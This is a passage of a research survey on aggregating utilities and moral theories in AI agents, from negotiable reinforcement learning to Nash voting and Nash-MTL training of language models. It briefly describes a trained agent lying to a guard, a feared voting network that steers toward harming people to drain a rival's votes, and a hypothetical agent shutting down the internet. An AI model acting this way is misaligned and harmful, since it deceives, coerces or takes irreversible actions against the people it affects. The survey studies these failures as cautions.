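In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves, which would remove the ties. But on a slightly curved frontier, a small change in credence would still move the choice a long way.

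### Harsanyi's theorem

So far, each compromise has had its own weights. Harsanyi's theorem, which critics used against Garrabrant's married couple, gives a reason to use the same weights in every situation. Pitis (2023) applies the theorem to artificial agents in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, with a weaker unanimity condition that only requires the agent to be indifferent between two prospects whenever every party is. The weights are still fixed, but some may be negative unless the agent also shares any preference that all the parties share. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that when the condition holds only approximately, the agent's utility is still approximately a weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

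Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights unspecified, and a bargain can supply them. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists Peter Diamond's 1967 paper among the objections to the theorem about equity. Diamond argued that a society might reasonably prefer tossing a coin for an indivisible good to handing it to one person. The Nash rule also ranks the coin toss higher, and an agent gives up that preference when it adopts fixed weights.

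Fixed weights also fail if the parties discount the future at different rates. In Pitis's example, an agent decides each day whether to play or work by adding up the discounted value of both. Play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay, while work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth. Working forever is worth 3.00, playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, and playing forever is worth 1.00. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work tomorrow. But it repeats the same calculation tomorrow, so it plays forever and gets the worst of the three. Pitis solves this by keeping one extra number for each objective, which records how much discounting has accumulated. By the second day, play's weight has fallen to 0.5 and work's only to 0.9, so the agent starts working.

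### When the parties disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Critch considers two parties, such as nations or a married couple, who jointly build a machine but make different predictions. In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will either divide a cake between them or give it all to one of them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one.

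If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. This policy is in effect a bet, and both prefer it, but no fixed weights produce it. With fixed weights, the robot ignores the color. It gives everything to Bob if Alice's weight is below one third, splits the cake if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives everything to Alice if her weight is above two thirds.

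The robot therefore has to change the weights according to what it sees. Before it starts, each party's expected utility is an average over the possible observations, using that party's own probabilities. The weighted sum of these expectations has a separate part for each observation o, and the robot can choose its action for each one separately. After observing o, it should maximise

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o]

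where P₁(o) is the probability that party 1 gave to the observation and E₁ is an expectation calculated with party 1's beliefs. If the weights start equal and the robot sees red, they become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Action after seeing red | Alice | Bob | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
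| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for both parties, if and only if it follows this rule at every step for some starting weights. The theorem assumes that the machine runs for a finite number of steps, remembers everything, and can choose randomly between whole policies at the start. It also assumes that the parties know the policy and each other's beliefs, and don't want to revise their own beliefs any further after hearing the other's. When their beliefs agree, the probabilities cancel and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a machine that ignores party 2 can be Pareto optimal, so the parties still have to bargain, and what each would get without a deal still matters.

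Economists had already proved that a planner who maximises expected utility and respects unanimity must follow one person alone if people's beliefs differ. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, cites these proofs and extends the problem to people who are unsure of their own probabilities. Even then, the planner has to ignore somebody unless there is one forecast that everyone considers most plausible. Critch's machine avoids this because it doesn't keep its forecasts separate from its values. The weight it gives Alice's share depends on the color it has seen.

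### The frozen lake experiment

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule on a small grid representing a frozen lake. Party 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed, while party 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five would slip. In a world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Party 2 had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so party 1's relative weight had risen about sixfold. In a world with slips, the first move failed. Party 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

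This shows the rule working as designed but gives little evidence about more realistic cases. A referee of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* observed that the agent plans from models it already has and learns nothing from reward, so the name "reinforcement learning" is misleading. Another referee doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough.

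The parties may not want to state their beliefs honestly either. The cake example shows that a party can gain by lying, although one referee hoped that the rule would discourage cheating because it rewards accurate forecasts. Suppose Alice claims to give red only a 30% chance, while the starting weights stay equal and Bob is honest. If the robot sees red, Alice's and Bob's weights are in a ratio of 0.3 to 0.1, and she still gets the whole cake. If it sees green, the ratio is 0.7 to 0.9, close enough for the robot to split the cake. By her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 she would expect if she reported honestly. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems.

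### From several owners to several goals

The same mathematics can describe one agent that is unsure which goal is right. Critch's proof imagines a hidden coin that determines both how the world works and which utility function is correct. For a single agent, the coin's probabilities can be its credences, and multiplying them by P(o) applies Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability after an observation. Critch calls the coin a fiction and notes that many people consider it a mistake to mix claims about what is with claims about what ought to be. But he suggests that a person who updated this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

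Whether this makes sense depends on the hypotheses. Utilitarianism and Kantianism don't make different predictions about the weather, so a storm shouldn't change their weights. But a religious creed may combine commandments with prophecies. Suppose an agent has 50% credence in a creed that gives a flood this year a 90% chance, and 50% in a secular view that gives it 10%. If no flood comes, its credence in the creed falls to 10%. This is reasonable if the commandments and the prophecy are either both right or both wrong. If the agent thinks the commandments have an even chance of being right without the prophecy, it should split the creed into two equally likely hypotheses, one with the creed's forecast and one with the secular forecast. Its total credence in the commandments then falls only to about 36%.

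An AI system that is unsure what its user wants often has hypotheses that combine a possible goal with predictions about the user's behavior, because a person's goals help to predict what they will say and do. When the system updates on that behavior, it is ordinary learning about what the user wants rather than the settling of a bet between goals.

### Losing influence through a bad forecast

The complaint is more serious for separate parties, because predicting the color of a cake badly doesn't make someone's interests matter less. Critch answers that both parties wanted the bet. Alice expects her own weight to rise from 0.5 to an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and Bob expects the same for himself. But they can't both be right. If red and green are equally likely, the bet gives each of them an average of 15, whereas splitting the cake would have given each 20.

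Agreement of this kind is like a duel that both fighters welcome because each expects to win. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) mentions this example among its reasons for doubting that unanimity should always count. Pitis makes a similar objection to the 2018 paper, that the result is bad for the group if the machine knows more than its owners, and recommends combining their probabilities first. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) averages the beliefs and respects unanimity only about options on which beliefs agree. Averaging Alice's and Bob's beliefs gives red a 50% chance, and the robot always splits the cake. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) lets a group keep several beliefs and withhold judgment when they conflict, but the robot must still choose how to divide the cake.

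Another possible protection is a minimum weight for each party. With a minimum of 0.4, neither weight could rise above 0.6, and the robot would again split the cake every time. Each party would expect 20 instead of 27, which is a real loss if their beliefs are well founded. Nations sharing a powerful AI system may still prefer to have a minimum, because a nation whose weight had fallen to almost nothing would have little reason to keep honoring the contract. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, hope that attractive terms for joint ownership would help prevent an arms race, but acknowledge that the parties must remain willing to honor the contract after the bets are settled.

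Some of the harshest results come from claims of certainty. If party 1 on the frozen lake had given slips a 1% chance instead of 0%, a slip on the first move would have reduced its weight from one half to about 5%, and about fourteen successful moves would have restored it. Avoiding zero probabilities also matters within a single agent. Suppose an AI assistant assumes that its user either values health and always acts accordingly or cares only about pleasure. The first time the user eats a doughnut, the assistant permanently rules out health as a goal. It could avoid this mistake by also considering that the user might value health but sometimes give in to temptation.

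## Reinforcement-learning agents that vote between ethical theories

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained agents that had to learn by trial and error how to act when uncertain which of several rival ethical theories was right. The agent on the frozen lake, by contrast, planned from models that its designers supplied.

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it learns a policy, or rule for choosing an action in each state, that earns a high total reward. Ecoffet and Lehman replace the single reward with a choiceworthiness score from each theory at every step. For each theory, the system learns a Q-value for every action, which is the total choiceworthiness to expect after taking that action. This estimate assumes that the agent's compromise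 policy, not the theory alone, will choose all later actions. The designer sets the credence in each theory in advance.

MEC is easy to train in this setting because the designer can weight each theory's scores by its credence and add them into one reward. But the result depends on the units each theory's scores are in. When Ecoffet and Lehman changed a deontological theory's penalty for causing a harm from −1 to −10, the agent's decisions changed a great deal, although the theory still ranked every gamble the same way. They therefore looked for methods in which a theory's influence depends on its credence, not the scale of its scores.

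### Nash voting

The first method, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget of votes for an episode, which is one run of the task. A neural network represents each theory. At each step, it casts votes of any size for or against every available action. The system multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. It then deducts the size of the votes from each network's budget. If a network's votes exceed its remaining budget, the system shrinks them to fit, and the network has no votes for the rest of the episode. Each network learns to maximise choiceworthiness according to its own theory.

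Nash voting is named after the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The Nash bargaining solution is a different idea, though it also comes from John Nash. Nash voting has no agreements or disagreement point, and its outcome can be worse for every theory than some available alternative. It resembles a moral parliament whose delegates can save votes for later but can't promise them to each other.

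Giving every theory the same budget and scaling its votes by credence avoids a version of Sophie's problem with counting theories. Suppose instead that each theory's budget equals its credence, and a vote of size v uses v² of the budget. With 40% credence, deontology can cast a vote of √0.4, or about 0.63, and utilitarianism wins with √0.6, or about 0.77. If the designer then divides deontology into two versions with 20% each, their votes add up to 2√0.2, or about 0.89, and deontology wins. With equal budgets and scaled votes, the division makes no difference. In the main experiments, a vote of size v uses only v of the budget, because Ecoffet and Lehman found that training was less stable with v².

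### Variance voting

The second method leaves no room for tactics. The system calculates each theory's vote for action a in state s directly from its Q-values:

pᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here pᵢ is the credence and μᵢ(s) is the theory's average Q-value over the actions available in state s. To find σᵢ, the system takes the variance of the Q-values across actions, averages it over the states the agent encounters, and takes the square root. This is spread normalisation, extended from single choices to sequences. Ecoffet and Lehman show that it follows from Nash voting with a squared cost if votes must reflect each theory's actual preferences and the sequence of states is fixed.

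Each theory's Q-values have to account for the other theories' influence on later actions. In one test, the agent could save the people on a track by pushing a large man in front of a trolley, but it first had to lie to a guard who was protecting him. Q-learning, a standard training method, assumes that the agent will later take whichever action the theory rates best. Utilitarianism therefore voted heavily for the lie, because its Q-values assumed that the push would follow, and then often lost the vote on the push. The agent had then lied without saving anyone, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman's algorithm, Variance-SARSA, learns from the action the joint policy takes next, and this removed the pointless lies except for a few caused by unstable training.

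### One trolley, and then two

In the main experiments, a trolley moves one square at a time across a small grid towards X people, and the agent can divert it by standing on a switch. X varied between 1 and 10 during training. The numbers below are the choiceworthiness of each outcome in the classic dilemma.

| Theory | Divert the trolley into one bystander | Let it hit X people |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
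| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won no matter how many people (X) were on the track. When there is only one decision, saving votes has no benefit, so both networks use all their votes and the method becomes majority rule. Ecoffet and Lehman then put two dilemmas in each episode. Each network had a single vote budget for both dilemmas and didn't know the second X during the first. The agent's choice in the first dilemma now depended somewhat on the stakes, because when X was small it was better to save votes for the second.

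Variance voting responded to the stakes even with a single dilemma, but only because X varied in training. If X had always been 10, dividing by the spread would have made the choice equally important on both theories, and the theory with more credence would have won again. The range of X matters too. In a simplified version that treats the dilemma as a single choice between two actions, with X spread evenly from 1 to 10, the agent diverts the trolley from ten people if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 37%. With X spread evenly from 1 to 100, it needs about 86%. If its credence is between those two figures, the developer's choice of training scenarios determines whether it saves the ten people.

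The double trolley problem adds a compromise option. The agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley into two people, or do nothing.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert into two | Let it hit X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Altered deontology | −1 | −4 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly as good as pushing under utilitarianism and nearly as good as doing nothing under deontology, but Nash voting never selected it, apart from minor artifacts. Suppose utilitarianism has 51% credence and each theory has a budget of 1. Utilitarianism can then win outright, so it has nothing to gain by compromising. It puts its whole budget on pushing, for a total of 0.51. If deontology uses its whole budget to oppose pushing, pushing still has 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, and the other actions have 0. If deontology backs diverting instead,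 diverting loses by 0.49 to 0.51.

The compromise did appear in another experiment, where each network was randomly assigned one of the three theories in the table during training, so its opponent's theory was uncertain. The altered deontology was included to make the opponent's votes harder to predict, not as a serious theory. When Ecoffet and Lehman then tested utilitarianism against ordinary deontology, the agent occasionally diverted the trolley. Under variance voting, the agent diverted it whenever the credences were fairly similar, and more readily as X rose.

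### The doomsday button

Variance voting did worse when the agent gained an option that no theory favors. In this version of the classic dilemma, the agent can also trigger a disaster, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never triggered it, but in many cases where it would previously have diverted the trolley, it now did nothing. Adding the disaster weakens utilitarianism's vote by widening the spread of its values, as the migraine research did to Abdullah's all-species theory. In the simplified version, the agent needs about 78% credence in utilitarianism to save ten people, up from about 37% without the disaster.

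Nash voting gave the same results with and without the button, since no network has to use votes against an option that no network supports. Deleting dominated options would also protect variance voting, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this fails if the agent has even a little credence in a third theory that favors the disaster.

### Unstable training

The results come from a single training run per variant, and in several runs the agent's decisions never settled. Ecoffet and Lehman plotted these decisions twenty times during each run. When the decisions kept changing, they published the plot that seemed to them closest to the equilibrium. Nash voting was unstable in the guard problem, in the repeated classic dilemma and in the experiment with unknown opponents. When they repeated the double trolley problem within an episode, it was so unstable that they could not tell whether an equilibrium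 existed. This is a problem for Nash voting because it relied on repetition to be sensitive to stakes.

Variance voting was more stable, with mild oscillation in the guard problem, but Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which it can never settle. The agent has equal credence in two theories, and its first action determines which of two states comes next. Whichever action it takes, the next state increases the spread of the values assigned by the theory that favored that action. That theory's vote then weakens, the agent switches to the other action, and the same thing happens to the other theory. Choosing each action half the time would be stable, but Variance-SARSA only learns policies that don't randomize.

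They also raise a worry about Nash voting that they did not test. A network might learn to create situations in which a rival theory has a lot at stake, so that the rival uses up its votes. For example, a utilitarian network could steer the agent towards people it might harm, forcing the deontological network to spend votes to prevent each harm. This would work like a threat in bargaining, though no designer would have programmed it and no party announced it. The networks would have little opportunity to do this in a small grid, but far more in an agent that acts for weeks in the real world.

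### Bargaining over the double trolley

A cooperative rule gives quite different results in the double trolley problem. The following are new calculations for X = 5. The anti-utopia point is (−5, −4), with the utilitarian value first, so pushing gains (4, 0), diverting gains (3, 3) and doing nothing gains (0, 4). The Nash bargaining rule diverts the trolley for any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 75%. The variance voting column again treats the dilemma as a single choice, with X ranging from 1 to 10 in training.

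| Credence in utilitarianism | Nash voting | Variance voting | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing with probability 0.6, otherwise divert |
| 40% | Nothing | Divert | Divert |
| 60% | Push | Divert | Divert |
| 90% | Push | Push | Push with probability 0.6, otherwise divert |

A weighted sum also finds the compromise, as in the earlier example with three options, and bargaining differs mainly by producing lotteries at the extremes. Bargaining is also less sensitive to X, the number of people on the track. At 10% credence in utilitarianism, the bargaining agent does nothing with probability 0.6 whether X is 5 or 5,000. With the table's numbers unadjusted, MEC diverts the trolley once X is above 11.

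The disagreement point matters here as well. If the disagreement point is to do nothing, the agent never intervenes, just as Sophie had to keep silent when silence was the default.

Another candidate for the disagreement point is the outcome of competition. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) uses this in machine learning with several objectives, though not ethical ones. The method first finds a competitive Nash equilibrium between the objectives and takes each objective's loss there as the disagreement point. It then looks for a solution that improves on all of these losses by maximising the product of the improvements. This gives the disagreement point a definite meaning and would repair a wasteful equilibrium. It would not help in the double trolley problem, where the competitive outcome at 60% credence in utilitarianism is to push the man. No other option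 is better according to utilitarianism, so bargaining could not improve the outcome for every theory.

Lotteries are also a problem for an agent that makes many decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine an agent with 0.1% credence in an anti-technology theory that favors shutting down the internet forever. If the agent picks a theory at random at each step, in proportion to its credences, it has about a 63% chance of shutting down the internet within a thousand steps, and it will eventually do so. Drawing only once would help with a single agent, but not if many teams deployed agents that each made their own draw. The Nash bargaining rule has the same problem when it starts from the anti-utopia point, since it also gives the shutdown a probability of 0.1%.

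### Ranking theories instead of weighting them

Much of the later work drops credences. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), the people responsible for a system rank the theories instead, with ties allowed. In the test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbor Carla. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live, but Carla may die without her supply.

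The planner assesses every possible outcome in hindsight. An outcome gives grounds for regret if it violates a theory that another action would have respected, and if the chosen action was more likely than that alternative to violate the theory. The planner selects the policy with the lowest probability of such regret. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies, partly because they think randomness may be unacceptable in ethical decisions. That objection would also rule out most of the bargained lotteries above.

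*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh et al., 2026) provides 98 trolley-style environments for testing such agents. It puts moral norms in a strict order and scores a policy by a weighted sum in which the higher norm counts overwhelmingly more. One environment closely resembles the double trolley problem: doing nothing kills five people, flipping a switch kills three, and pushing someone kills one. If the norm against personally harming anyone comes first, it has a weight of 200 and the norm of minimising deaths has a weight of 1. The best policy is then to flip the switch, because the first norm forbids only the push and flipping the switch kills fewer people than doing nothing. If the order is reversed, the best policy is to push. Flipping the switch is only an apparent compromise, because the first norm permits both that and doing nothing, and the agent never trades one norm against another. The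 standard safe-reinforcement-learning methods tested on the benchmark showed serious limitations.

### Merging scores from language models

Other systems get their moral judgments from language models. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (2025), Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan first train an agent on an ordinary task. They then prompt GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, to score the agent's possible actions from five perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. A formula merges the scores into an extra reward, and a penalty keeps the agent from straying too far from its original behavior.

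The formula comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors. It gives less weight to a source the more it disagrees with the others. This makes sense for sensors, since a thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken. It is harder to justify for moral theories, because a theory isn't less likely to be true just because the designer included four others that disagree with it. A theory's influence depends on its agreement with the others and not on its credence, so adding a perspective similar to one already on the list could shift the result.

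In one test, a robot had to fetch milk from across a room while soothing crying babies and avoiding sleeping ones. In another, a car had to avoid collisions while rescuing grandmothers stuck in traffic. Dubey and colleagues compared their formula with a majority vote, the highest single score and a plain average. Their formula did best overall on the secondary goals, though not on staying in lane. A hand-written reward worked better in the milk task. The language model sometimes sent the robot through a sleeping baby it had just identified, even when another route was equally short. The larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better.

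*Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) merges answers instead of scores. It fine-tunes five copies of a language model, one each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A further model learns from examples how to combine their answers to suit a given moral profile. The profile works somewhat like a set of credences, but the model doesn't follow an explicit rule for combining the answers.

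In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) objects to both systems. In Dubey and colleagues' design, the moral scores affect how the agent pursues its task but not whether it should pursue the task at all. Weights learned in advance also can't account for how discussion may change what a dilemma seems to be about. Yaacov proposes a system that would weigh arguments in plain language, but has not built it. The first objection also applies to a bargaining agent, unless abandoning the task is among the options it bargains over.

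### Credences without a bargain

Two projects deal with only part of the problem, since neither combines ethical theories into a decision. *MoralReason* (2025) trains a language model to reason within one moral framework at a time. On unfamiliar cases, the model's score for deontological reasoning rose from 0.207 to 0.657 before declining, while training for virtue ethics brought no improvement. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (2026), Aijaz, Goel and colleagues built a classifier that describes a moral dilemma as a mixture of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, with 88.89% accuracy on 450 cases. The proportions add up to 1, as credences do, but they measure how well each theory describes the case, not how likely the theory is to be right. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) does discuss MEC as a rule for combining theories into a decision.

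Szabo and Modgil let credences depend on the action as well as the theory. Their firefighting robot can predict the result of rescuing the patient better than the result of saving the insulin, so it gives utilitarianism less credence when evaluating the insulin option. They prove that MEC and similar rules can choose an option that every theory ranks below another. Suppose option A is worth 10 on Theory 1 and 2 on Theory 2, and option B is worth 9 and 1. If the credences are 20% and 80% for A but 80% and 20% for B, A scores 3.6 and B scores 7.4. Szabo and Modgil compare this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't consider it clearly a mistake. A bargaining rule would not choose B, because A is better on both theories.

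### Negotiation between people and agents

None of these systems bargains between ethical theories inside one agent. Later work that uses negotiation usually has people or separate agents as the parties. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) prompts a language model to list everyone a situation affects, simulate a negotiation between them for mutual benefit, and treat the result as the moral answer. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two language-model agents negotiate an allocation, but only one is told to follow an ethical framework. The other is either an unaligned baseline or deliberately biased, so the experiment tests whether an ethical agent can negotiate effectively against such an opponent, not how to divide influence between credible theories.

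*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) comes closer to a moral parliament. Six language-model personas, including representatives of ethical theories, debated a medical dilemma. When Zohny kept the facts of the case the same but replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist with a Kantian and a legal adviser, the other four personas all changed their final positions. The result therefore depended on which personas took part. A parliament of this kind would need a principled way to choose its members, and debate alone doesn't give each delegate influence in proportion to the credence in its theory.

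Some evidence suggests that people find bargained outcomes fairer. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked participants to choose the best compromise between three equally large groups. In one example, a proposal that saves the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit has a larger sum than one that saves each of them $51, but a smaller product. When choosing by sum and choosing by product led to different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product. The language models tested differed from the participants in important ways. However, the two rules led to different proposals in only about 17% of randomly generated cases. Participants were also judging what is fair to groups of people, who really gain or lose. The study did not test whether they would want the same rule for ethical theories, of which at most one is true.

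## Bargaining between objectives in language models

Developers want a language model to do several things, such as answer correctly, keep its answers short and avoid causing harm. Training that improves one of these can make another worse. One approach is to treat the objectives as parties to a bargain during training, where the outcome is a change to the model. Another is to leave training unchanged and have the finished model work out, before it acts, what the people affected would agree to.

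### A bargain at every training step

A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts in many small steps. For each objective, the gradient is the direction of change that improves that objective fastest, and its length measures how fast. Ordinary training on several objectives adds the gradients and moves the parameters in the resulting direction, so an objective with a much longer gradient than the others mostly determines that direction.

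*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) replaced this addition with a bargain. The available outcomes in its method, Nash-MTL, are all parameter changes up to a small fixed size. The disagreement point is no change, which gives every objective a gain of 0. A change Δ gives objective i a gain of about gᵢ·Δ, where gᵢ is the objective's gradient. This is the gradient's length times the distance moved along it. The method searches for the change with the largest product of gains.

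Maximising the product is the same as maximising log(g₁·Δ) + log(g₂·Δ) + …. A longer step in the same direction raises every gain, so the best step has the maximum size and only its direction remains to be found. The sum of logarithms rises fastest in the direction g₁/(g₁·Δ) + g₂/(g₂·Δ) + …. If Δ pointed anywhere else, turning it slightly towards this direction would raise the sum. At the best step the two directions are therefore the same, and apart from its overall length the step is

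Δ = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …, where αᵢ × (gᵢ·Δ) = 1

Each objective's weight is 1 divided by its gain from the joint step, so an objective that gains little gets a large weight. These are the weights 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ) that turn a Nash settlement into a weighted sum, except that training recalculates them at every step. Because the weights and the joint step depend on each other, a computer has to solve for both together, usually by approximation.

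Suppose the gradients are (10, 0) and (0, 1). Adding them gives (10, 1), which points almost entirely in the first objective's direction. The Nash weights are 0.1 and 1, and the step is (1, 1). With two objectives, the rule always scales the gradients to equal length and adds them. With three or more, the angles between them also matter. An objective's weight rises if the other gradients point against its own gradient and falls if they point the same way.

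Navon and colleagues tested the method on images, molecules and a simulated robot. When one network trained this way predicted 11 properties of molecules, its average error was 62% worse than that of separate networks, compared with 178% worse when they added the objectives together. On ten robot tasks, the method succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 90% for separate networks and 49% for an ordinary shared network. But it was slow, taking 41 seconds per training episode against 7. Recalculating the weights only every hundred steps cut this to 8 seconds and lowered its success rate to 87%.

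### Duplicate objectives and equal angles

Nash-MTL treats all objectives equally, so the step it selects depends on how a developer counts them. Suppose two objectives have the gradient (1, 0) and a third has (0, 1). For a step of length 1, the rule selects (0.82, 0.58), whereas with one copy of each gradient it would select (0.71, 0.71). Navon and colleagues exclude exact duplicates by assumption, but near-duplicates have almost the same effect. A developer who measures brevity in two similar ways would unintentionally push the model towards brevity.

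*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) multiplies each logarithm by a preference weight. Each objective's weight in the step, multiplied by its gain, then equals its preference weight. If the two duplicate objectives have preference weights of a quarter each and the third has a half, the step is again (0.71, 0.71). Developers choose the preference weights in training, but an agent bargaining between candidate goals could use its credences in those goals.

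An earlier method, IMTL-G, which Navon and colleagues use for comparison, takes the step that makes the same angle with every gradient. When no gradient points against another, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. For a step of fixed length, an objective gains most when the step follows its own gradient, and the cosine of the angle between the step and that gradient is the fraction of this maximum it gets. Equal angles give every objective the same fraction. With two objectives, IMTL-G gives the same result as Nash-MTL. In the example with duplicates, it selects (0.71, 0.71) without preference weights. But Navon and colleagues point out that it can choose an inefficient step to keep these fractions equal, a weakness the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also has with three or more moral theories. On the molecules, IMTL-G did 77% worse than separate networks, while Nash-MTL did 62% worse.

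### Interference between objectives

Lu and Jiang (2026) tested Nash-MTL, eight other weighting methods and a new method of their own, COVER, on language models in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. For mathematics problems, they rewarded accuracy (a correct final answer), clarity (showing the steps and marking the answer) and conciseness (being shorter than the average training response so far). Their main experiments used REINFORCE++, a reinforcement-learning method that makes highly rewarded responses more likely. They then repeated the mathematics experiments with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt and limits how much each update can change the model.

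A run counted as interference if one objective fell clearly below its peak while another improved. The table shows how many of the ten methods led to interference on each of three small models.

| Model | REINFORCE++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base version | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base version | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Nash-MTL led to interference on both Qwen2.5 models, whichever training method Lu and Jiang used. Under REINFORCE++, each model's accuracy fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak, but Nash-MTL caused no interference on Qwen3. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of weighting rule. Lu and Jiang also found interference in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but they trained those with simpler rules, so the results provide little evidence about how Nash-MTL would behave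 in larger models.

Most of the lost accuracy came from training on the objectives together. When Lu and Jiang trained the Qwen2.5 base model on accuracy alone, it finished at 54%. With equal weights on all three objectives, it finished at 36%, and its average response had shrunk from 989 to 113 tokens (words or pieces of words). The objectives' gradients rarely pointed against each other, so a method that checks only for conflicting gradients would have detected few problems.

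Lu and Jiang explain part of the problem with a covariance rule. A small training step improves an objective if responses with higher combined scores tend to score higher on that objective. Suppose a model produces either short, clear, wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards, or long, unclear, correct ones, which earn only one. Training then makes the wrong answers more common. But the covariance was negative for fewer than 1% of prompts in the mathematics experiments, so the rule doesn't explain why accuracy fell from its peak there.

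COVER raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target, the Qwen2.5 base model finished at 44% accuracy instead of 36%, but its conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. In a summarization task, summaries still shrank to about four tokens with COVER.

Lu and Jiang report exact figures for Nash-MTL on an instruction-following test with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. They measured "helpfulness" by length, up to 150 words, so it conflicts with conciseness. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs. MGDA is an older method that finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients.

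| Method | Helpfulness | Following instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 ± 0.31 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| MGDA | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| COVER | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.89 ± 0.02 |

Nash-MTL did slightly worse than equal weights on two of the three objectives, and its helpfulness varied greatly between runs. The product of the three averages was also lower for the bargaining method, at 0.41 compared with 0.45 for equal weights. Helpfulness fell by about 0.13 on average from its starting value of about 0.76, even though the rule is supposed to improve every objective at each step.

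### Why fair steps need not produce a fair model

The product gᵢ·Δ approximates the gain accurately only for a very small change, and a training program estimates the gradients from a limited sample of responses. A step that should help every objective may therefore harm one. Lu and Jiang's program also solves for the Nash weights only approximately and caps them at 1,000 to keep training stable. Small errors could add up over hundreds of steps.

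Even exact steps could lead to a lopsided result, because each step starts a new bargain with the current model as its disagreement point, regardless of how well each objective was doing at the start or how much it has gained since. Suppose a model has two parameters and each of two objectives has an ideal setting for them. The ideals are 10 units apart, and each objective's loss is the squared distance from its ideal. With very small steps, the Nash rule always moves the model at equal angles to the two ideals, so both distances shrink at the same rate until the model is on the line between the ideals. The last column shows the result of a single Nash bargain over the final settings, with the starting model as the disagreement point.

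| Starting distances from the two ideals | Final distances, bargaining at each step | Final distances, one bargain |
|---|---|---|
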